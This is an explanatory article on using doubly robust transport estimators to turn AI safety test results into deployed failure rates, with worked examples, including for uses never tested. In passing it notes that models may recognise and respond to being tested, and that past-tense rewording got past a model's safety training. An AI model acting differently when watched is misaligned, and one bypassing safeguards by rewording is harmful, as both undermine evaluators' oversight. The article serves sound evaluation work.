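# Doubly robust estimates of deployed AI safety from test results, when some uses were never tested

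## What is being estimated, and the assumptions it rests on

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something unsafe, such as giving a wrong drug dose, deleting a file or helping with a fraud, on a chosen set of tests. People deciding whether to release the model, or what safeguards to put around it, need to know how often it will do the same thing in actual use. Doubly robust transport estimation is a statistical method for estimating that rate from the test results. It combines two fitted models, one predicting how often the AI model fails in each kind of situation and the other predicting which situations turn up in the tests. In large samples, it gives the right answer if either fitted model is correct. Statisticians developed it mainly for medicine and the social sciences. One of its conditions is that every kind of use has some chance of appearing in the tests, which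 is hard to meet for an AI model that people use for almost anything.

The two figures can differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evaluation gap": performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. In one study it cites, language models fine-tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than their counterparts to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet the two groups had similar scores on benchmarks, the fixed question sets used to compare models.

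### The deployed failure rate

The quantity wanted is the average failure rate over the deployment population, which means all the interactions the model will have in use, counted at their real frequencies. Each interaction belongs to a context, a kind of situation described by measured features such as topic, type of user, access to tools and length. Write x for a context. Let F = 1 if the model fails in an interaction and F = 0 if it does not, and let D = 1 for interactions from the tests and D = 0 for interactions from deployment. The deployed failure rate (the "estimand", in statistical language) is then

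ψ = E[F | D = 0] = Σₓ P(x | D = 0) × P(F = 1 | x, D = 0).

In words: take the failure rate in each context, multiply it by that context's share of deployment, and add up the results.

The formula does not define what counts as one interaction, and the estimate depends on that definition. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its cases from automated driving, proposes an "evaluation contract" in which evaluators state the opportunity over which they measure performance and the deployment distribution to which their claim applies. For a chatbot, the opportunity could be a single turn, a conversation or a month of one person's use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, forecasts about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. If every conversation had ten turns and none contained more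 than one violation, this would equal about 86 violations per 100,000 conversations.

The population also needs to be defined carefully. OpenAI's forecast covers text-only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, so it is not a direct estimate for other conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol had no deployment conversations before its release, so OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which targets the same ψ. It requires real conversations that the new model can continue and a grader for the results. Transport estimation needs only the features of each deployment interaction, but it relies on stronger assumptions. With either method, an estimate made before release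 assumes that future users will resemble present ones.

### An example with four contexts

Suppose people use an assistant for everyday chat, coding, medical advice and long tasks with tools, such as booking a trip or reorganising a company's files, and its developer has run 1,000 tests.

| Context | Share of deployment | Tests | Failures | Failure rate in tests | Contribution to deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
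| Everyday chat | 60% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Coding | 25% | 300 | 6 | 2% | 0.5 points |
| Medical advice | 10% | 500 | 30 | 6% | 0.6 points |
| Long tasks with tools | 5% | 0 | none observed | unknown | unknown |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | 1.7 points plus the unknown part |

The raw average is 38 failures in 1,000 tests, or 3.8%. It weights each context by its number of tests. Medical advice is only a tenth of use, but it accounts for half the tests and 30 of the 38 failures. If we weight each context by its share of deployed use instead, the three tested contexts contribute 1.7 percentage points to the failure rate. The other 5% of use is long tasks with tools, which were never tested, so their contribution is unknown. The raw average would equal the deployed rate only by coincidence, if those tasks failed 42% of the time.

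Evaluators choose a lopsided mix of tests because they want many where a failure would do the most harm, and they learn little from easy tests that every model passes. Developers themselves therefore warn against reading the scores as rates of failure in use. The main safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use difficult examples from production data, built around cases in which the company's existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI cautions alongside the scores that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The GPT-5.6 card includes the same caution a few paragraphs before its forecast of the deployed rate.

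More tests with the same mix of questions would give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. With 1,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval around 3.8% runs from roughly 2.6% to 5.0%. With 100,000, it would run from roughly 3.7% to 3.9%, but the estimate would still be for a mix of questions that no user population resembles.

The deployed rate also differs in this respect from the quantities in NIST AI 800-3, a framework for analysing benchmark results that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those. They estimate both for 22 leading language models on three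 benchmarks. A chart in *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the framework, shows wider intervals for generalized accuracy, because these also account for which items happened to be included in the benchmark. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

In the four-context example, both measures have the same best estimate when expressed as failure rates, 3.8%. One is the failure rate on these 1,000 items, and the other is the rate on an endless supply of items in the same proportions of 20% chat, 30% coding and 50% medical advice. Neither is the failure rate in deployment. Generalized accuracy would equal accuracy in deployment if the benchmark were a random sample of deployment, but a deliberately difficult benchmark is not a random sample.

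### The data and the two fitted models

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) uses a data layout that suits AI evaluation well. It combines features and outcomes from a source population with a random sample from a target population that has features only. Here the source is the test population, the interactions from which the evaluation items come, and each test has a graded outcome. The target is the deployment population, for which the developer has logs showing what sort of interaction took place but not whether the model failed. The developer could grade the logs, but this costs money and may intrude on users, and automatic graders lose precision on rare behaviour, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges for its own forecasts.

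The outcome model is a fitted prediction of the failure rate in each context. A driving instructor makes a similar prediction when they expect a learner to make a mistake at one roundabout in twenty and at one junction in a hundred. In the four-context example, the model is the column of observed rates. With dozens of features, most combinations have few tests or none, so the evaluator needs a regression or a machine-learning method that uses results from similar combinations.

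The selection model predicts whether an interaction with given features comes from the tests or from deployment. In the driving example, this is like reading a description of a trip and guessing whether an examiner was in the car. Suppose the assistant's developer pools the 1,000 tests with 1,000 logged interactions. If 200 of the tests and 600 of the logs are everyday chat, a chat interaction in the pool has a 25% probability of coming from the tests. The transport weight is the ratio of logs to tests, so everyday chat has a weight of 3, meaning it is 3 times as common in deployment as in the tests. Coding has a weight of about 0.83 and medical advice 0.2. Long tasks with tools have 50 logs and no tests, so their weight is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

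The evaluator doesn't need to pool equal numbers of tests and logs. Using ten times as many logs would change every probability in the selection model, but it would multiply every ratio by the same constant, which the evaluator can divide out. More generally, Morrison and colleagues prove that researchers can still recover the target when they sample the two populations separately and at unknown, unequal rates. A doubly robust estimator uses both fitted models so that each can compensate for errors in the other.

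### Exchangeability

Neither fitted model uses a graded interaction from deployment, so something has to justify applying failure rates from the tests there. The justification is exchangeability, the assumption that in a given context the model fails equally often in tests and in deployment:

P(F = 1 | x, D = 0) = P(F = 1 | x, D = 1).

For a learner driver, this assumption means that on a given kind of road, in given weather, the driver makes mistakes as often with the examiner in the car as without. The mix of roads on the test route can differ from that of everyday driving by any amount, provided the driver behaves the same way on each kind of road.

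With this assumption the deployed rate becomes something the data can supply. Splitting ψ by context is always legitimate. Exchangeability then allows the evaluator to replace the unseen failure rate in each deployment context with the rate in the matching test context, which gives

ψ = E[ E[F | X, D = 1] | D = 0 ].

The inner average comes from the tests and the outer one from the logs.

The assumption is less likely to hold when tests are hand-picked. If the 500 medical tests came from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, as the items in OpenAI's benchmarks did, then the 6% is the rate for hard medical questions, and applying it to all medical questions would overstate the deployed rate. Adding difficulty to the features would fix this only if the logs also recorded difficulty.

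The estimate can also be too optimistic. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to estimate a language model's performance on two altered versions of it. One version changes surface details such as the numbers in a problem, and the other changes the logic needed to solve it. A standard doubly robust estimate, which adjusts only for observed differences, overstated performance on both versions, and by more on the one with changed logic. The error arose because the measured features did not capture some property of the problems that affected performance. Although the experiment concerns mathematical accuracy, the same mechanism would apply to safety.

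Ulichney and Coston (2026) point out in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that exchangeability is not directly testable. A test would need graded outcomes from deployment, which are the data evaluators lack. They must instead defend the assumption with arguments about how the items came about and what the features leave out, and with separate experiments, including some on models that recognise when they are being tested.

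### Positivity, and two ways for it to fail

The inner average in the last formula is defined only for contexts that were tested. Positivity is the assumption that every context x found in deployment has some chance of appearing in the tests, or P(D = 1 | x) > 0. If a driving test never includes a motorway, its results don't show how the learner drives on one, even if the learner takes the test many times and drives honestly in it.

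That is a structural failure, meaning that the way the evaluators make their tests gives the context a probability of zero. In the four-context example, suppose the test software sends the model one message, grades one reply and cannot connect tools. Long tasks with tools are then strictly untested, and test coverage, the share of deployment in contexts with some tests, is 95%. Some structural failures have more serious causes. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluating some dangerous capabilities might require prompting a model to engage in dangerous activities, such as certain tasks in weapons development. Other contexts have no tests because nobody thought of them before release.

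In a practical failure of positivity, a context can appear in the tests but seldom does. Suppose the developer adds tools to the test software and manages one long task among the thousand tests. Positivity now formally holds, but the transport weight for that context is 50. If the evaluator relies on the observed rate, the estimate for the whole deployment population moves by five percentage points depending on whether that one test passes. Morrison and colleagues' condition rules out only a probability of exactly zero. Ulichney and Coston require a finite limit on how much more common any context may be in the target than in the source. A limit of 50 would formally meet that requirement but still leave the developer with very little evidence about that context.

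Running more tests of the same design will eventually fix a practical failure, but a structural failure needs a new kind of test or an assumption from outside the data. A zero in the table could come from either failure. If evaluators draw items from a pool in which one in a thousand is a long task with tools, 1,000 draws will contain none about 37% of the time. Telling the two failures apart requires knowing how the test items were chosen.

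Adding features can make exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy. Bengio and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. If an evaluator's features do not record tense, past-tense requests share a context with the present-tense requests in the tests. The model fails more often on the past-tense requests, so exchangeability is false, but nothing in the data shows it. If the features do record tense, past-tense requests form a separate context with no tests, and the evaluator can see that positivity fails. The second situation is preferable, but the number of tests limits how finely an evaluator can divide the contexts. Dividing medical advice by twenty specialties, five languages and three lengths of conversation makes 300 contexts, and the 500 medical tests would then average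 fewer than two per context.

### What comes from other fields

The mathematics of estimating a target average from a source sample is well established, and so is double robustness, which goes back to work on missing data in the 1990s. The applications are mostly medical. Morrison and colleagues estimated how well a lung cancer diagnosis model, built on data from a screening trial, would perform among everyone in the United States eligible for screening. Ulichney and Coston used intensive-care records and also handled outcomes missing for part of the source sample, which the four-context example leaves out. Their method treats the predictor as a black box, so it could be a language model that scores cases. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is closer to AI evaluation, applying such estimators to ratings of AI outputs when the raters differ from the population of interest. There appears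 to be no published AI safety evaluation that combines a doubly robust estimate of a deployed failure rate with a treatment of untested contexts, so that combination is an adaptation, and some of its parts are better established than others.

The formulas in Morrison and colleagues keep their form when the failure indicator F replaces their loss, which is the distance between a prediction and a patient's actual outcome. The assumptions are harder to justify in a safety evaluation. Whether a patient has lung cancer does not depend on which data set holds the record, whereas an AI model produces the outcome itself and may respond to signs that it is in a test. Trial patients also come from a definable population, while evaluation items may come from a few people's sense of what is worth asking, in which case the "probability" that a context enters the tests has no clear meaning. AI evaluators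 have an advantage over medical researchers here because they make the tests. They can fix and record the chance of each context in advance, so that only the deployment side of the transport weight remains to be estimated.

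## How the doubly robust estimator works when every context has been tested

Leaving aside long tasks with tools, the three tested contexts (everyday chat, coding and medical advice) together contribute 1.7 percentage points to the deployed failure rate. An evaluator can calculate this by hand, but with dozens of features they have to fit an outcome model and a selection model, either of which may be wrong. In large samples, the doubly robust estimator still gives 1.7 points if only one of the models is wrong.

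### Two estimates that need one model each

The simplest method uses the outcome model, which predicts a failure rate m(x) for each context x. The evaluator averages m(x) over all logged interactions. If the predictions match the observed rates, the average is the correct 1.7 points. But if the regression has too few terms, it might predict 2% for everyday chat, the same as for coding. Chat would then contribute 1.2 points instead of 0.6, and the estimate would be 2.3 points. Collecting more logs would not help, because the error is in the prediction.

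The other method reweights the graded tests, using the transport weight:

w(x) = P(x | D = 0) / P(x | D = 1).

The evaluator multiplies each test's result by its weight and averages over the tests. The 2 chat failures count 3 times each, the 6 coding failures 0.83 times and the 30 medical failures 0.2 times. That makes 6 + 5 + 6 = 17 weighted failures per 1,000 tests, which is again 1.7 points.

The weights come from the selection model. Let p(x) be the probability that an interaction with features x comes from the tests, in a pool of n₁ tests and n₀ logs. Then

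w(x) = (n₁ / n₀) × (1 − p(x)) / p(x).

The last fraction is the odds that the interaction comes from the logs, and n₁ / n₀ corrects for how many interactions the evaluator pooled from each source. An evaluator could instead estimate the two frequencies separately and divide, but Morrison and colleagues point out that this becomes hard with even a moderate number of features, whereas many established methods can predict a probability from many features. If the selection model is wrong and gives chat a weight of 5, the weighted failures are 10 + 5 + 6 = 21 per 1,000, and the estimate is 2.1 points.

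### Combining them

The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model's average and corrects it with the weighted tests:

estimate = mean over logs of m(x) + mean over tests of w(x) × (F − m(x)).

The first term is the outcome-only estimate. The second uses the outcome model's prediction errors on the tests, which the evaluator can measure because every test has a graded result. The weights scale each error according to how common its context is in deployment.

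The outcome model that wrongly predicts a 2% failure rate for everyday chat predicts 4 failures in the 200 chat tests, but only 2 occurred. The 2 extra predicted failures each have a weight of 3, which makes 6 per 1,000 tests, so the correction is −0.6 percentage points. The predictions for coding and medical advice match the test results and need no correction. The estimate is therefore 2.3% − 0.6% = 1.7%, which is correct.

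If the outcome model is right but the weight for chat is wrongly set to 5 instead of 3, the estimate is again 1.7 points. The model predicts 2 chat failures and 2 occur, so its errors add up to zero, and multiplying them by either weight gives zero. The table adds two cases in which both models are wrong about chat.

| Predicted failure rate for chat (true: 1%) | Fitted weight for chat (true: 3) | Outcome model only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
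|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

### Why one correct model is enough

Write μ(x) for the true failure rate in context x, which exchangeability makes the same in tests and deployment, and ŵ(x) for the fitted weight. Because w(x) × P(x | D = 1) = P(x | D = 0), the deployment average of any quantity equals its test average after multiplying by w. This step needs positivity, since no weight can turn a zero test frequency into a positive deployment frequency. It allows all the pieces to be written as averages over the tests:

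- the true rate is E[wμ | D = 1];
- the outcome model's average over the logs is E[wm | D = 1];
- the correction is E[ŵ(μ − m) | D = 1].

Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives the error that remains however much data the evaluator collects:

error = E[(ŵ − w) × (μ − m) | D = 1].

The estimator's bias is the error in the weight times the error in the outcome model, averaged over the tests. The bias is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is correct in every context. It is also zero if neither is correct everywhere but at least one is correct in each context. For example, if the only contexts are chat and medical advice, the weights could be correct for chat and the outcome model correct for medical advice.

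If the weights and predictions are both slightly wrong, the estimate's error is the product of two small errors, but if both are badly wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. In the table's fourth row, chat is 20% of the tests, its weight is too high by 2 and its true rate is 1 point below the prediction, so the error is 0.2 × 2 × (−1) = −0.4 points. In the fifth row the error is −0.8 points, which is larger in size than the outcome model's own error of 0.6. When only one context's prediction is wrong, the correction increases the error whenever that context's fitted weight is more than double its true weight. The fifth row's estimate of 0.9 points would also make the assistant look about twice as safe as it is.

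Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, warn that combining a wrong outcome model with highly variable weights can do worse than using that model alone. Kang and Schafer (2007) similarly found, for missing data, that "two wrong models are not better than one" in at least some settings.

### Cross-fitting and the rate condition

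A flexible outcome model can disable the correction. Suppose a machine-learning model memorises all 1,000 test results. Then F − m(x) is zero for each test, so the correction is also zero, even if the model's predictions for the logs are poor.

Cross-fitting prevents this by never using a test to fit the model that predicts it. The evaluator splits the data at random into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them and computes the estimator's terms on the fifth. The evaluator repeats this for each part and averages the results. Evaluation sets often contain many variants of one prompt, and these should stay in the same part. Otherwise, the model will be fitted on a near copy of the test it predicts.

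*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combined cross-fitting with formulas in which small errors in the fitted models have almost no effect on the final estimate. The doubly robust estimator is one such formula, because its error depends on the product of its two models' errors. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) measured how much cross-fitting and these formulas each contribute. They used records of American households to simulate 10,000 data sets in which pension-plan eligibility raised savings by a known amount, about $6,889, and then estimated that effect with random forests.

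| Method | Bias | Interval coverage (target: 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, cross-fitted | $47 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust, not cross-fitted | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model only, cross-fitted | $595 | 83.4% |
| Weighting only, cross-fitted | $756 | 85.1% |

Most of the gain here came from combining the two models. Cross-fitting mattered far more in another of their simulations, which had 200 candidate predictors, only six of them useful. There, the 95% intervals from one machine-learning method contained the true value in none of the 1,000 runs without cross-fitting and in 95.9% of runs with it.

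A valid confidence interval also requires the product of the two errors to shrink faster than the sampling error, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. The usual benchmark is for each model's error to fall faster than n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so two errors of about 0.1 multiply to roughly the size of the sampling error. A machine-learning model used alone would have to reach an error of 0.01, which is much harder.

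Even the easier n^(−1/4) rate may be unattainable. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method achieves it for a problem with many features and no simplifying structure, and that many of the theoretical guarantees do not apply to standard software with its default settings. They also re-analysed a study of pay on an online job platform, where the features included the text of job postings, and found that reasonable choices of machine-learning method could lead to qualitatively different conclusions. Prompts are also text, so an evaluator should expect the same sensitivity and try several methods.

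The requirement applies to the product of the two models' errors, so a very accurate selection model can make up for a poor outcome model. Evaluators who set each context's chance of being tested and have millions of logs can estimate the transport weights closely if the features are simple enough to count. The outcome model then mainly reduces noise in the estimate.

The random split adds some noise to the estimate. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues repeated one estimate with five different splits and got answers from $3,204 to $3,486, a spread of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median, with a standard error that allows for the variation between splits.

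### The standard error

If both fitted models are accurate enough, the evaluator can calculate the standard error as though they were known exactly. With separate random samples of tests and logs, its square is

variance of m(x) over the logs / n₀ + variance of w(x) × (F − m(x)) over the tests / n₁.

For the three tested contexts, with 1,000 tests, 1,000 logs and correct models, this gives a standard error of 0.48 points and a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.6 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the tests. Everyday chat accounts for about three quarters of the variance, because only 200 tests represent 60% of use. Moving 300 tests from medical advice to chat would reduce the standard error to about 0.38 points. A developer may still prefer the original mix, which is better for finding medical failures.

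The formula works badly when failures are very rare. If the 200 chat tests had produced no failures, an outcome model that copied the observed rate would predict zero, every miss would be zero, and chat would add nothing to the variance from the tests. But if the true failure rate were 1.5%, 200 tests would produce no failures about 5% of the time, and chat would contribute 0.9 points to the deployed rate. For the rarest and most serious failures, evaluators therefore need an exact binomial limit or a similar method in each context.

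Evaluators may also want separate rates for particular groups of users, such as teenagers. Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022) prove in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* that a doubly robust estimator that carries treatment effects within groups over from one data set to another is approximately normally distributed in large samples, even when its models are fitted by machine learning. Each group still needs enough tests of its own for that approximation to be useful.

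### From missing data to model performance

The method began with *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994), which proposed a class of estimators for studies in which some subjects lack some of the explanatory variables. Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins showed in 1999 that an estimator of this kind was doubly robust, according to the history in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (Bang and Robins, 2005). Bang and Robins argue that outside a designed experiment, nobody can be sure that either model is right, so having two chances to get one right may be the best available option.

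A deployment log is a record whose outcome is missing, so the missing-data method applies to transport with only the terms renamed. Dahabreh and colleagues used this idea to carry the results of clinical trials over to patients who did not take part. In one of their simulations, with about 200 trial participants in a cohort of 2,000 and all the fitted models correct, simply using the trial result gave a bias of 0.77, while the doubly robust estimates had almost none. The variance was 0.08 for the outcome model alone, 0.15 to 0.26 for three doubly robust versions, and 1.1 to 4.5 for weighting alone. Protection against a wrong outcome model therefore came with roughly two to three times the variance of using the outcome model alone.

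The choice between the three versions matters when failures are rare. The plain formula can return an impossible answer. For example, with a fitted weight of 12 for chat and a predicted rate of 2%, the three tested contexts would together contribute −0.1 points to the failure rate. The second version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests, which makes the estimate more stable when weights vary a lot. The third fits the outcome model as a regression weighted by the transport weights, then averages its predictions over the target population. If the regression is logistic, its predictions always lie between 0 and 100%, so the estimate does too.

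Dahabreh and colleagues then applied the estimators to a trial of heart surgery. Among eligible patients with complete records, 731 had joined the trial and 955 had declined to have their treatment chosen at random. Ten-year mortality after surgery was 17.4% in the trial, and the doubly robust estimates for those who declined were all 18.7%. Outcome-only and weighting estimates lay between 18.2% and 18.9%. This agreement suggests that the choice of model made little difference, and an evaluator can run the same comparison on an AI system with almost no extra work. The comparison doesn't test exchangeability, which all the estimators assume.

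Morrison and colleagues estimated the performance of a prediction model instead of a treatment effect, which brings the method close to AI evaluation. Their simulations measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Each of the 1,000 runs had 1,000 observations with ten features. The squares of some features affected both the outcome and an observation's chance of being in the source data, and the "wrong" models left those squares out.

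| Estimator | Fitted models | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|
| Source average | none | −12% |
| Weighting only | correct | 0.07% |
| Weighting only | wrong | −2.9% |
| Outcome model only | correct | 0.08% |
| Outcome model only | wrong | −9.4% |
| Doubly robust | both correct | 0.01% |
| Doubly robust | selection model wrong | 0.05% |
| Doubly robust | outcome model wrong | −0.15% |
| Doubly robust | both wrong | −6.4% |

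The results match the product formula. The bias almost vanished when one model was wrong, but was more than half that of the unadjusted average when both were. With both wrong, weighting alone, using the same wrong selection model, would have come closer to the true value. When Morrison and colleagues replaced both models with flexible curves that could learn the squares from the data, the bias fell to −1.1%. This is a good reason to use flexible models when nobody knows the right equation.

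In the lung cancer application, the source was a screening trial with 25,825 usable participants, half used to build the diagnosis model and half to test it. The target sample was 189 people from a national health survey who would have qualified for the trial. Only 6% of trial participants had not finished high school, compared with 36% of the target population, and only 4% had previously had cancer, compared with 22%. The doubly robust estimate of the Brier score was 0.049, with a standard error of 0.0067. Weighting gave 0.052 and the outcome model alone gave 0.049. All three estimates were substantially higher, meaning worse, than the average in the trial data.

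Nobody could check that answer, because the survey did not track who later developed cancer. Morrison and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis in which they divided the trial's own participants into an artificial source and target, 1,000 times over, and compared the estimates with the known outcomes in the target. The unadjusted average was off by 11%, and the doubly robust estimate by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works on real medical records, but it provides little evidence about exchangeability, which held automatically because the division depended only on measured features.

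### When only summaries of deployment are available

The selection model needs individual logs, which outside evaluators such as academic groups or government institutes often lack. A company might still publish summary statistics, such as the share of conversations on each topic and their average length. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) addresses the equivalent problem in medicine, where privacy rules often prevent access to patient records.

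The first of the two methods is entropy balancing. The evaluator weights the tests so that the weighted averages of their features match the published averages, using the weights closest to equal that achieve this. The estimate is the weighted failure rate. The method requires no separate outcome model, yet it is doubly robust in a limited sense. It converges to the truth if either the failure rate or the logarithm of the true transport weight is a linear function of the published features.

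Both conditions can fail when a combination of features matters. Suppose a company publishes the share of conversations about medicine and the share from teenagers, but not the share in which teenagers ask about medicine. If the assistant fails mostly in those conversations, and they are more common in deployment than you would expect from the two shares, balanced weights will understate the failure rate. Sheng and colleagues simulated this kind of gap with a yes-or-no outcome. The 95% intervals from entropy balancing contained the true value 88% of the time with 500 source and 250 target observations, but only 76% of the time with 1,000 of each, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. A company that wants to help outside evaluators should therefore publish cross-tabulations as well as averages for each feature.

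Their second method lets the evaluator specify a richer formula for the weights, including combinations that the summaries leave out, and fits it to the published figures. In the same simulations, its intervals contained the truth 94.6% of the time. But those simulations were designed so that the formula was correct, and the method has no outcome model to fall back on if the formula is wrong. An evaluator with more published figures than the formula needs can partly check it by running a statistical test of whether the spare figures also match after weighting.

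Sheng and colleagues tried both methods on breast cancer records for which they knew the true death rates. The source was 3,140 patients diagnosed in 2010 with a median household income above $75,000, and the target was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015 with a median household income below $40,000. Entropy balancing moved the estimated death rates over the first two years closer to the true ones but left a gap. For the richer method, they had to choose which combination to add. The check rejected tumour size with cancer stage and tumour size with hormone-receptor status, but did not reject tumour size with age. With that formula, the estimates were close to the true death rates, which lay inside the 95% intervals. They had only one published figure available for the check, so it could catch only some wrong formulas.

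## What goes wrong when a context was never tested

The 1.7 points cover only 95% of the assistant's use. The other 5%, long tasks with tools, was never tested, so an evaluator who wants one rate for the whole deployment population has to supply a rate for that part some other way. Software for the doubly robust estimator will do this without a warning. It calculates transport weights only for the tests, so an untested context never causes a division by zero, and it uses the outcome model's predictions for that part of deployment.

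### The extra error

The estimator adds the average of the outcome model's predictions over the logs to the average of its weighted prediction errors over the tests. Predictions for long tasks with tools enter the first average because the logs include those tasks. If those predictions are wrong, the second average cannot correct them, because the tests include no such tasks.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) derive this split in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* for systems that recommend products or films. The developer wants to know how a new rule for choosing items would have performed, but has records only from an old rule that never showed some of them. The part of the estimator for those unshown items consists entirely of a regression's predictions.

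For AI tests, let U be the set of untested contexts and μ(x) the true failure rate in deployment. In tested contexts the earlier algebra still applies and leaves the product of the two models' errors. Each untested context adds its share of deployment times the error in its prediction:

error = E[(ŵ − w) × (μ − m) | D = 1] + Σ₍ₓ in U₎ P(x | D = 0) × (m(x) − μ(x)).

The second term equals the untested share of deployment times the outcome model's average error on that share. The transport weights don't appear in it, so a better selection model cannot reduce it. Double robustness normally requires only one of the two models to be correct, but in U it has to be the outcome model. *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation to Causal inferences* notes that the estimator can still converge to the truth without positivity if the outcome model is correct both where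 there are data and where there are none.

Weighting alone doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to guessing zero for whatever the evaluator counts in the untested context. If the evaluator counts failures, the weighted tests give a deployed failure rate of 1.7%, as though long tasks with tools never failed. If the evaluator counts successes, the same tests and weights give a success rate of 93.3%, or a failure rate of 6.7%, as though those tasks always failed. Sachdeva and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shifted their rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0, which badly hurt the method that used only weighting. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a failure rate of 1.79% whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. This implicitly assumes that long tasks with tools fail at the average rate of the three tested contexts, weighted by their shares of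 deployment.

### Why more tests make it worse

Suppose the outcome model predicts that long tasks with tools fail 2% of the time, the same as coding, but the true rate is 20%. The estimate is 1.7 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.8%, and the true deployed rate is 1.7 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.7%. The difference of −0.9 points is the extra term, which is 5% of deployment times an error of −18 points.

The table shows the effect of running more tests in the same proportions. The calculations treat the deployment shares as known, the 2% guess as fixed, and the failure rates observed in the tested contexts as the true rates. The last column gives the interval coverage, which is how often an interval calculated this way would contain the true value of 2.7%.

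| Tests | Estimate | 95% interval | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.9% to 2.7% | about 53% |
| 4,000 | 1.8% | 1.3% to 2.3% | about 4% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% to 2.1% | less than 0.01% |

With 1,000 tests, the interval barely includes the true value. With 10,000, the true value is almost six standard errors from the estimate, so the extra tests have made the developer confident in a wrong answer. Sachdeva and colleagues likewise conclude that estimates from recommendation data fail because of bias, so the usual remedies for noisy weights don't help.

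A few tests of the untested use would help far more. If the developer moved 100 of the original 1,000 tests from medical advice to long tasks with tools, the estimate would centre on 2.7%, with an interval from about 1.7% to 3.7%, hardly wider than the original. Building test software that can run such tasks is expensive, which may be why nobody had tested them.

### Where the guess comes from

An outcome model always predicts something for an untested context, and the prediction depends heavily on the type of model. In a different, hypothetical set of tests, short tasks without tools fail 1% of the time, short tasks with tools 3%, and long tasks without tools 4%. No test covers long tasks with tools. For those tasks, a linear regression adds 2 points for tools and 3 points for length, and predicts 6%. A logistic regression multiplies the odds instead and predicts about 11%. A random forest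 averages the results of existing tests, so it cannot predict more than 4%. All three can reproduce the observed rates exactly, so held-out tests give no reason to prefer one.

*Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) describes this choice in terms of the weight each method gives the data. The linear prediction of 6% is 3% + 4% − 1%, so it gives short tasks without tools a weight of −1. Ordinary regression allows such negative weights, which help it match the features of the target group but make the answer depend more on the model. Methods that forbid them extrapolate less. In the four-context example, an outcome model that only averages test results could predict at most 6%, the rate for medical advice, for long tasks with tools. The estimate would then be 2.0%, still well below the truth.

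Extrapolating to an untested context can work. *Comparing the performance of estimators for transporting trial treatment effects* reports simulations in which part of the target population had no counterpart in the trial. When outcomes followed a straight line into the region without data, the doubly robust estimators and the outcome model alone both had minimal bias. The simulation's designers knew the line continued, but an evaluator would have to argue for it from what they know about the AI model. For example, an agent that makes one uncorrected mistake in every hundred steps will fail far more often on a hundred-step task than a trend fitted to five-step tasks might suggest.

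There is also reason to expect the guess to be too optimistic. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a recommendation system is likely to give zero probability to items that perform badly, so the missing data are disproportionately about bad items. AI evaluators often seek out difficult cases, which counteracts this bias, but they may still leave out situations that are too long, expensive or dangerous to run, where failure rates are plausibly high.

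The guess can also matter when tests are scarce. *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026) points out that double robustness is a large-sample property and may not hold in finite samples. If a context is so rare in the test pool that a set of tests happens to include no examples of it, the estimate relies on the outcome model for that context, just as it does for one the evaluator could never have tested.

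### How finely to define a context

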